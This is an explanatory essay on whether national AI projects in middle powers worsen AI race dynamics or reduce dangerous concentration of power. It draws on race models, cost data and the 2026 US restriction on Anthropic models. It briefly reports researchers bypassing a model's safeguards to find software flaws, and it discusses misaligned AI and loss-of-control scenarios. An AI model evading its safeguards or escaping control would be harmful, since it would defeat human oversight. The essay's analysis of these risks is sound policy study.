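# Do national AI projects worsen the AI race? Views in the AI safety community

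## What national AI projects are and why safety researchers disagree about them

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the world becomes safer or more dangerous when more countries build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of these models today. Some other governments have begun or are considering national AI projects, which are efforts that a government funds or directs to build advanced AI models under its own control. Most of these countries are middle powers, meaning they have substantial AI talent, money or chip industry but no frontier developer on the American or Chinese scale. The usual examples are the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

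Safety researchers who worry about new projects fear that they will worsen race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to sacrifice safety for speed because a rival may build advanced AI first. Those who want more projects fear concentration of power, meaning control of decisive AI capabilities by very few firms, officials or states.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a causal diagram of how competition between states might develop. Each nation puts chips, electricity, water and skilled staff into AI until it reaches a limit. An arms race can start once governments base decisions on how their AI power compares with an adversary's, and each side then also has a motive to damage the other's supplies. The model is qualitative and has not yet been turned into a simulation, so it does not estimate probabilities. It does suggest asking whether a national project would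 change the comparison that rival governments are watching. Many of the projects that governments now announce probably would not.

### Four meanings of "sovereign AI"

Governments usually describe these projects as sovereign AI, a phrase that covers programmes costing anywhere from a few million dollars to tens of billions. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, defined it as a policy of putting AI models, infrastructure and data into domestic hands. Clancy and Naugle treat it as a matter of degree and propose measuring what fraction of the compute and what fraction of the frontier models a country uses are its own. (Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models.) Several countries are on course to own much of the compute they use but none of the frontier models. In practice, people use the phrase for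 at least four different things.

One kind of national AI project is a domestic data centre. In 2024 the French government spent about $44 million to add some 1,500 AI chips to Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer near Paris that researchers and start-ups can use. The United Arab Emirates is hosting a far larger site, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Hosting a data centre does not put it beyond the reach of foreign law. According to the London think tank Chatham House, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies with US headquarters to hand over data they store abroad, so US law can still reach a US-owned data centre in Canada or Germany. Ownership also gives a government limited control when operations are abroad. Liu and Turobov found in *AI supply chain country report* (2026) that Swiss-based companies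 hold nine positions in the AI supply chain while operations on Swiss territory account for one, and that Vietnam's firms hold one position while its territory hosts four. They add that neither a company's home country nor the location of its operations is enough to establish government control.

Another approach, and by far the cheapest, is to adapt existing models to local needs. Taiwan built its TAIDE model for $7.4 million by training Meta's freely available Llama models further on Taiwanese government and media text. Singapore put about $52 million into SEA-LION, a family of models for 11 Southeast Asian languages. Its developers trained the first version from scratch and based later ones on Llama and Google's Gemma. The first version had at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with an estimated 1.8 trillion in OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Chavez, it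 beat GPT-4 at judging the emotional tone of text in the region's languages but performed worse overall. The motives for these projects are mainly language and culture. For example, when users asked a model that Taiwan's national academy was testing in 2023 for the date of National Day, it gave the date of China's National Day instead of Taiwan's.

A more ambitious aim is to be a fast follower, a developer that tries to stay a few months behind the frontier at lower cost by skipping other people's failed experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A follower can learn what worked from publications and rumour, or train on a leading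 model's answers. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong, spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over twelve months. Neither is a national project, but many governments could afford to spend as much.

It is unclear how much of that gap comes from following. If followers skip the exploring, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, which fits, but Z.ai's was 12.3%, close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues also describe a political weakness in the strategy in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Followers rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but security agencies in the leading states may press companies to stop releasing these models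 once they become dangerous enough.

The last meaning is an attempt to reach the frontier, with a model that matches the best American and Chinese ones and a research programme that keeps it there. The worry about racing is mainly about this kind of project. It also applies in part to a fast follower, because a leader with a rival three months behind has little time for caution. A Thai-language chatbot or a university supercomputer adds almost nothing to the pressure on a leading developer. The effect of data centres is less certain, because chips that a government buys for hospitals and start-ups can later train a large model, and a suspicious rival may plan for that.

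### What the frontier costs

In a November 2025 memo, 29 researchers (Abecassis et al.) put the United States at about 75% of world AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. They took these figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted compute up to May 2025 and described Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, as marginal. The percentages are shares of a sample, in which the clusters the memo charts for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million, and growth between the two counts explains only part of the difference.

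A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records instead of a list of known clusters. It puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The drop from 75% to 72% reflects the change of method and doesn't show that the American lead is shrinking. For the first half of 2026 alone, the US share was 78%, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* by 何 (2026). China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but its chips are weaker. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

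The price of a single training run can make the frontier look closer than it is. The most expensive run up to July 2026 cost some hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch AI's estimates. Abecassis and colleagues had projected a steeper climb, both for the run and for the cluster of chips that carries it out:

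| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Such estimates are very uncertain, but on either set of figures a rich country could pay for one training run. Staying at the frontier costs far more, because the developer also has to fund experiments before the run, serve the model to users afterwards and then start again. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and the infrastructure around it between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

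The computing capacity needed to compete also keeps growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so a country that adds the same amount each quarter will see its share of new capacity halve every nine months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if the trend continues, the leading machine in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need nine gigawatts of power. Even a well-funded project would depend on outside suppliers, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

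### Current national efforts

Most national programmes are small compared with those prices. South Korea, which has one of the most ambitious, announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, along with a new AI policy unit and a presidential secretary for AI. That sum would cover the up-front cost of about two one-gigawatt data centres. South Korea's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or government, and has described the contest between the United States and China as "neo-imperialism". The United Arab Emirates has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure, but has tied itself closely to American companies to do it. Germany's federal AI package is €5 billion, less than Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter.

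These figures are headline sums from Chatham House's review of national strategies. Such sums may cover many years, combine public and private money, and include spending on power lines and training courses as well as models, so they are a poor guide to how much a government will spend on frontier research.

The review argues that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, while middle powers want security, growth, better public services and models that reflect their own languages and values. It describes fully homegrown AI as unrealistic for the UK on economic and practical grounds. The division between these groups is not always clear. Mistral, the leading French developer, criticises what it calls a "religious" obsession with AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) but still markets itself as a frontier company.

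Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for a middle power to obtain advanced AI: import closed models, adopt open ones, back a national champion, or join a multinational partnership. They judge that a national champion would be expensive and behind the frontier, with each country paying to duplicate the same infrastructure. They think no single middle power could sustain a frontier programme without something like a wartime economy. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about individual countries but is more optimistic about what they could do together. These are forecasts, and a cheaper way of training models would undermine them. However, Poleg's companion chart supports them, showing that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute behind frontier models in Epoch AI's database. If these forecasts hold, a lone national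 project is unlikely to become a serious rival to the leaders, and a joint project has the best chance of any newcomer.

### The AI safety community and its three answers

The AI safety community is a loose group that includes research organizations such as the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, campaigners such as PauseAI, funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and many individual writers. Its members believe that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, through misuse or because its developers lose control of it, but they have no common position on national projects.

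The memo by Abecassis and colleagues shows that one can infer little about a person's view of new AI projects from their concern about safety. It urges middle powers to build frontier models together. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field and a prominent voice on AI's dangers; the head of the Paris centre; and a staff member of the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter asked developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Although their signatures do not bind their employers, people who would like the race to slow down have signed a plan that would add another entrant.

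Three broad answers recur:

- Do not add competitors, because each new frontier project increases the pressure to cut corners and gives any agreement to slow down one more party to satisfy.
- Do not leave AI to US firms, because whoever controls the most capable systems could cut other countries off, dictate terms to them or escape any check at home.
- Build jointly or not at all, because a shared international laboratory might spread control of the technology without setting off a dozen separate national efforts.

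The answers overlap more than it seems from the slogans. Abecassis and colleagues want a joint project because they do not trust the two leading states to control everyone else's access to AI. If their proposed laboratory succeeded, it would also be a new competitor.

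## How an additional project could make the race more dangerous

A new frontier project would increase the pressure to cut corners, add another party to any agreement to slow down, and be one more place where someone might build a system that nobody can control. How strong the project has to be before it matters depends on which of these effects is being considered.

### Less safety per developer

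*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition erodes safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the first to finish counts. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

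Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, but it has to give up enough safety to deter the runner-up from overtaking it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, which is also its chance of success. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, so it can expect just under s − Δ from overtaking and s(1 − e) from holding back. It therefore holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader has no reason to be less careful than that, so its safety level is min(1, Δ/e).

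With enmity at e = 1 and two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it tried for 0.5, its score would fall to 0.4, and the runner-up could beat that with a safety level just under 0.2. A third team with a capability of 0.3 changes nothing, because the leader still has to worry only about the team at 0.6. A third team at 0.8 cuts both the lead and the leader's safety to 0.1. Lower enmity leaves safety higher. At e = 0.5, the same newcomer would reduce it from 0.6 to 0.2. A newcomer can also increase safety if it overtakes everyone by a wide margin. In a close race between teams at 0.6 and 0.5, a new team at 0.9 would raise the winner's safety from 0.1 to 0.3.

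On average, though, extra teams make this race more dangerous. If n teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the expected gap between the top two teams is 1/(n+1). With e = 1, the average risk of disaster is n/(n+1), or 2/3 for two teams, 3/4 for three and 5/6 for five. Each extra team adds less risk than the one before, with the third adding about 8 percentage points and the eleventh less than 1.

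The result also depends on what the teams know and on how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues represent the latter with µ, the top of the range from which teams draw their capabilities. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety, because differences in skill usually decide the race. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Setting | What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
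|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Only its own | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Only its own | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Everyone's | 9.7% | 14.0% | 21.9% |

In the fifth row, extra teams reduce the risk. A team that knows just its own capability gambles only if it is weak, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. Frontier developers are probably closer to the last row, because they sell access to their models and publish test scores. Each therefore has a fair idea of how capable its rivals are, even if the newest models stay private for a while.

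The model simplifies by assuming that safety always slows development, that capabilities are fixed, and that no regulators or customers reward caution. However, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that competition can also encourage developers to publish safety work and scrutinise each other's systems. For national projects, the most misleading assumption is that a newcomer draws its capability from the same range as everyone else, since a middle power would start with only a few percent of American compute.

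The worked example is therefore a better guide than the averages, and it sets a demanding condition: a newcomer matters only if it gets closer to the leader than the current runner-up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If each country counts as one team, a national project would have to come within about six months of the American frontier to reduce the leader's safety.

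### More attempts

An extra project could add risk even if nobody hurried. A commenter made this argument under a copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems, which do what their makers intend, and others are misaligned systems, which have goals of their own. Better safety research raises the share of aligned balls and haste lowers it. Whatever the share, more projects mean more draws, and the projects have no shared process for deciding when to stop.

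If each project independently had a 5% chance of producing a catastrophically misaligned system, the chance of at least one such system would be 5% with one project, 14% with three and 23% with five.

This is a reason against new projects only if one bad system would do more harm than the good ones can prevent. The commenter believes it would, because people are easy to kill or extort and hard to protect. On this view, an aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one adds little safety.

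One of the post's authors replied that a single good project might save the rest by finding and sharing a reliable way to align AI, or by producing experimental evidence of danger that makes everyone else more careful. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it, and expected this benefit to outweigh the danger for the next few years. The author conceded that the balance could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. The commenter thought a shared solution would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to their competitors.

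The urn comparison probably overstates the risk that one more national project would add. Developers who use similar training methods may well fail in similar ways, so their risks are not independent. A fast follower that trains on a leading model's answers could copy some of that model's flaws along with its skills. A leading company can also draw many times, since it trains many models, so one cautious newcomer might add few draws to the total. Only systems powerful enough to do catastrophic harm count as draws.

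Theft is a simpler version of the same worry. Suppose three projects had equally advanced models, and a hostile government had a one-in-three chance of stealing from each. It would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one model. A national laboratory with weak security could expose capabilities that the leading companies had protected, but only if its own models, or models it had licensed from those companies, were good enough to be worth stealing.

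### Harder agreement

A government that builds frontier AI has to be part of any agreement to stop building it. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty whose governing council would start with only the United States and China, so that fewer parties have to approve changes and the agreement can respond faster. They want nearly every other country to join as an ordinary member, and would consider giving council seats to states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. A country with its own frontier project would have a strong claim to a seat.

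Each additional national project also adds to the work of checking compliance. Going from two governments that distrust each other to five raises the number of pairs that must check each other from one to ten. A shared inspectorate would reduce this work, though major powers may insist on doing some of the checking themselves. Rivalry between companies within one country is easier to manage because a single government can regulate all of them. Forethought's note concedes that racing becomes harder to regulate once Western projects are spread across several countries.

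A national project too far behind to affect the race could still limit how long a pause lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps two years. A new project that could catch up in one year would halve the time available for a pause, unless its government joined the agreement or the others forced it to stop. This is a stronger case against new projects than the averages in the race model, because it applies even if the newcomer hasn't reached the frontier.

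### Whether self-interest forces states to race

How hard it is to reach agreement also depends on what governments think they would gain by racing. Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with example payoffs for two states. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both therefore race, and each ends up with 2 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had held back.

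Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject those payoffs. They argue that racing raises the risk of losing control of AI or starting a war, either of which would hurt the winner too, and that winning may not bring lasting dominance. They add that a state can influence whether its rival races, so it should not treat the rival's choice as fixed.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model similar ideas formally, with two states. Each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people), and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. The main change from the 2013 model is that a catastrophe can be worse for a state than total defeat, so a state may prefer losing the race to risking a catastrophe. In the 2013 model, the most hostile teams considered a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

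The outcome then depends mostly on how costly the two states believe a loss of control would be, and on how far apart they are:

- If both consider the cost extremely high, each prefers to pause whatever the other does.
- If the cost is high but not overwhelming, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each needs to trust the other.
- If the leader is far ahead and afraid of catastrophe, it may pause while a less worried laggard races to overtake it.
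- If both fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are almost level.

Roussel and colleagues used only two states, which they justify by the concentration of compute and talent. They did not test the effect of a third, but their results suggest how it might matter. If every government feared catastrophe enough to pause whatever the others did, an additional project would not prevent a pause. But if a pause depended on trust, governments would have to believe the promises of each new builder as well. A middle power that entered late would most likely trail the leaders and might be tempted to continue while they paused, although it would have less reason to take the risk if it had no realistic chance of overtaking them.

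The 15% figure comes from surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes. It does not measure how much danger racing adds, and assuming that a pause removes all the risk is generous. The evidence that governments are becoming more worried is also indirect. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

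American leaders have often spoken as if the race were already on. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they conclude that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking China. If they are right, what governments announce matters as well as what they build. Chinese officials might see a large Japanese or European project as part of the American side, even if its founders wanted independence from Washington.

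### Projects that are far behind

In the race model, a project generations behind the leaders does not affect their safety levels. Its distance from the leaders is a less convincing answer to worries about the spread of models and know-how, and about politics.

A weak project that publishes its models adds little while better ones are freely available. That could change if American and Chinese security agencies stopped their companies from releasing the most capable open models, which 29 researchers warned in their memo might happen. A national project that kept publishing would then become a main source of what the two countries were trying to contain. It would also train engineers and build data centres that could support a more ambitious effort later. These effects are plausible, but they would take years, and a country can acquire much of this expertise by adapting existing models.

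There is already some evidence that rival projects add to political pressure against pausing or regulating AI. After the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the announcement as a reason not to pause, according to Roussel and colleagues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has used competition with China to argue against particular regulations, including rules on copyrighted training material. The rival did not have to be ahead in either case. South Korea's announced AI investment is larger than Alibaba's, but it is much less useful to American opponents of regulation, because South Korea is an ally and few people in Washington fear that it will dominate the world.

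A government that has spent billions on a national developer has a financial interest in that developer's success, so its ministers may be slower to support rules that would delay the next model.

### Leicht's objection, and the rules for new builders

The policy writer Anton Leicht says in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates have mostly hesitated to back European data centres and frontier models because these might create "another party to the AI race". He offers no survey to support this, and the 29 researchers who called for a joint frontier project are clear exceptions.

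Leicht considers this a bad reason to oppose European model building, although he thinks building models would be economically unwise. His objection to the argument is mainly political. He argues that middle powers have little influence over AI development in the United States and China, and that their governments will stop listening to advocates who ask them to give up national advantages for the world's benefit. He thinks advocates would do more good by helping these governments prepare for AI-enabled crime, job losses and instability. He adds that middle powers that feel threatened enough might use their control over parts of the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development, which could make the world less stable.

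An extra frontier project could still do harm, but for these reasons opposing one might hurt safety advocates more than it helps, particularly if the project would never have reached the frontier. This argument against opposing projects is weaker for a well-funded joint project, which is more likely to affect the leaders, so advocates have more reason to care how it is run.

Binding safety rules could make a new developer less dangerous, because a developer that must take precautions cannot skip them to move faster. The European Union's AI Act sets such rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A European company that built a frontier model for the market would have to comply,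 but a government laboratory working only on defence might not, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Leicht doubts that the Commission will enforce the rules once they become a real burden, because American developers can ask their government to intervene. A European project would not have that protection, so the law might restrain it more than the American companies it was trying to catch up with. However, a European government that had paid for the model might press the Commission to be lenient.

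## The case that concentration in US firms is its own risk

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defence against cyberattacks. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no quick way to check nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the order as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

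The order came after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It then trained a new filter that blocked the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

### What allies lost

Ordinary users abroad lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, until 1 July. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, as the company had promised in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, but foreign partners had to wait for further talks between Anthropic and the government. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists allied cyber defenders and foreign AI safety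 institutes among those who lost out.

The European Union lost access it had been offered but had not yet started using. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get access, and Agence Europe described talks about how to make that access secure. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Some companies were affected more directly. Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to both models, SC Media UK reports.

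Losing access for nineteen days to a model that had been on sale for only three days cannot have done much economic damage. Allied governments worried more about the precedent. The US Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that the EU had spent weeks asking a private company for access, only for Washington to block it overnight. A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed, so it barred a French engineer protecting a power grid but was not aimed at an American criminal.

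Companies can also decide on their own to deny allies access to their models. In September Anthropic declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute a pre-release version of Mythos 5.1 but gave one to similar American bodies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The episode was partly encouraging for people who want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI, because one government took a model off the market worldwide within hours. If five countries had frontier developers, all five governments would have to act. But the order stopped people from using the models and did not stop Anthropic from developing the next ones. Chatham House also sees this weakness in controls of this kind.

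### Dependency or weakness

Seven months before the order, Abecassis and colleagues had warned that a country without frontier AI would have to choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopted American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government could copy sensitive data that passed through the models, hold back the best versions, or threaten to cut off the service. The models would also reflect values that someone else had chosen, and the terms of trade could get worse. Abecassis and colleagues consider public services a particular problem, because citizens cannot opt out of them the way a company can change supplier.

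A country that avoids foreign AI to escape this becomes weak. Its industries fall behind in productivity and science, and its armed forces may face AI-assisted attacks that they cannot stop. The gap could keep growing, because the leading countries can use their models to speed up their AI research.

The dilemma is less severe while several suppliers compete and their lead is short. Frederike, who writes about European technology policy on Substack, cites an Epoch AI estimate that other models now match the frontier after three to four months on average, down from as much as one or two years in 2023–24. A tax office loses very little by using a four-month-old model, but a bank under attack from criminals with the newest model could lose a great deal, so the argument is strongest for cybersecurity and defence. It would become stronger everywhere if AI-run research let the leaders widen their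 lead.

Building a frontier model would not end the dependency either. The memo's proposed joint laboratory would still need advanced chips, many of them sold by US companies, and the US government could withhold those just as it can withdraw a model. However, a country that owned a finished model could keep running it after a cut-off, which Anthropic's customers could not do in June.

### A single point of failure

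The memo's argument is mainly about national interest, and a truly reliable supply of American models would resolve most of its concerns. The safety argument against concentration would still apply. If one company or government had decisive AI and its leaders abused that power or made a disastrous mistake, nobody else would be strong enough to stop them. Americans have as much reason to fear this as Europeans do. The two arguments can also support different policies. For example, a national laboratory under an unaccountable government might free that country from dependency while making abuse of AI more likely.

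*Should there be just one western AGI project?*, by the research organisation Forethought, compares the danger of concentration with the danger of racing. It asks whether the West should merge its AI projects into one, which would end racing between Western companies but leave a single organisation with far more power than any of them has now. It gives three reasons to expect abuse:

- No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training an AI to obey one person.
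- The project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so a small group could keep them for itself.
- It would probably work more closely with the US government, which has limited attention to divide among projects, and so would be a weaker check on it.

All three make a coup easier, and a group with a monopoly on advanced AI might then hold power permanently. The note also questions whether merging would reduce racing overall, because China would probably speed up in response. Its best guess is that a merger is "probably net bad", but it stresses the uncertainty. The guess depends partly on how likely one thinks misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. Forethought's writers put the chance below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept much more concentration in exchange for a little less racing.

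This reasoning only partly carries over to national projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already compete, so the West has the several projects that the note prefers. A British or Japanese developer could add independence from the US government, which another American one could not. But to check American power it would have to be close to the frontier, and in the race model a close rival makes the leader cut back on safety. A project too weak to worsen the race would also do little to reduce concentration.

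In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 post for Forethought, Davidson expects US companies to build superintelligence and thinks the United States might then produce 99% of the world's economic output. If other countries kept some power, democracy would not fail everywhere if it failed in the United States, and Davidson thinks many middle-power democracies seem more stable than the American one. Middle powers would also have reasons to support competition between US AI companies, and might press the United States and China to pause or slow down.

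But a world with more independent powers is more likely to go to war. These powers may also race to build dangerous technology or hand decisions to AI systems they do not understand, and they would find it harder to control bioweapons. Even alerting middle powers to what is coming could speed up AI development. Davidson does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks, and admits to being biased by living in the UK.

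In the post, Davidson nevertheless advises middle powers against building frontier models because they would find it very hard to catch up, not because they would make the race worse. His advice therefore gives little support to those who oppose new projects on safety grounds, and a cheap way to reach the frontier would remove his main objection.

### Access deals and data centres

The simplest alternative to building a frontier model is to secure access to someone else's. Davidson suggests that middle powers host data centres for US developers in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in the companies once they go public, and use AI so widely that cutting off their access would be expensive. The economic hope is that AI companies will keep only part of the value AI creates. The rest would go to whoever owns the factories, skills and brands AI has to work with, most of which are outside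 the United States.

Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Europe 2031*, make a similar case through a fictional scenario. In it, Germany and France propose requiring European-made AI for critical public services, and the organisations that switch early become easy targets for ransomware because their defences are out of date. In 2029 the United States, short of compute, rations frontier AI by country and halves what most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. To avoid this, Juijn and colleagues recommend building tens of gigawatts of computing capacity in Europe with American partners, under European jurisdiction and with guaranteed access to frontier models. They doubt that Europe can still compete in large language models and would rather it focused on robotics and industrial AI. They also worry about AI safety and believe a stronger Europe would be a more responsible counterweight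 to the United States and China.

Frederike doubts that the plan would make Europe more independent. The plan aims for 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, which would mean growing from about 2 gigawatts to 55. Running constantly, that capacity would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra data centres would cost about $2 trillion. Most of them would run American models on American clouds, and Europe would probably have to offer tax breaks and looser environmental rules to attract them. Frederike's main objection is that the promised access to AI would not survive a compute shortage, because the guarantee holds "only as long as it costs Washington nothing". In the scenario itself, Washington rations AI because it is short of compute.

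Supporters of the plan could reply that Europe is rationed in the story because it failed to build the data centres, and that a government with 55 gigawatts of them on its territory could threaten to take them over. But chips are of limited use without the models, and the June order would have applied in Frankfurt as it did in San Francisco, because it depended on who was using the models, not where the computers were.

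A contract with Anthropic would not have helped either, since the company had to obey the order. An analysis from the University of Surrey therefore recommends that governments negotiate access with each other. A government could still cut off access under such an agreement, but doing so would harm its diplomatic relations.

Forethought's 2024 note suggests regulating the leading developer instead. A government could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights (the files that make up a trained model) of systems trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. This would limit any company's lead without creating a new lab. But only the US government could impose such rules on American companies, and it could also repeal them, so they would do more to protect the world from one powerful company than from the US government.

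### Using the chip supply as leverage

Allied countries could also supply chips only in return for access to frontier AI. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every leading chip factory needs, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts of the chip supply chain. Davidson argues that if the United States refused to share frontier AI, these countries should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. They could later demand kill switches on US data centres, which would let them destroy the hardware inside if the United States broke its promise to share access.

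Davidson concedes that selling to China is far outside what politicians will currently consider. It would also be a safety risk, because it would shrink the American lead and give the leader less room to be cautious. A kill switch is even more dangerous, since using it might start a war. The leverage may also not last. In *Europe 2031*, the US forces the Dutch to stop selling older machines to China in 2028 while other European states do little to help, and by 2031 the US is trying to take control of ASML.

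So far allied governments have not tied chips to models in this way. Axios reported that in late June 2026, while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement to secure the supply of AI chips and minerals. An executive at the Canadian developer Cohere described the emerging approach as working with American technology where possible and building around the rest.

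### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

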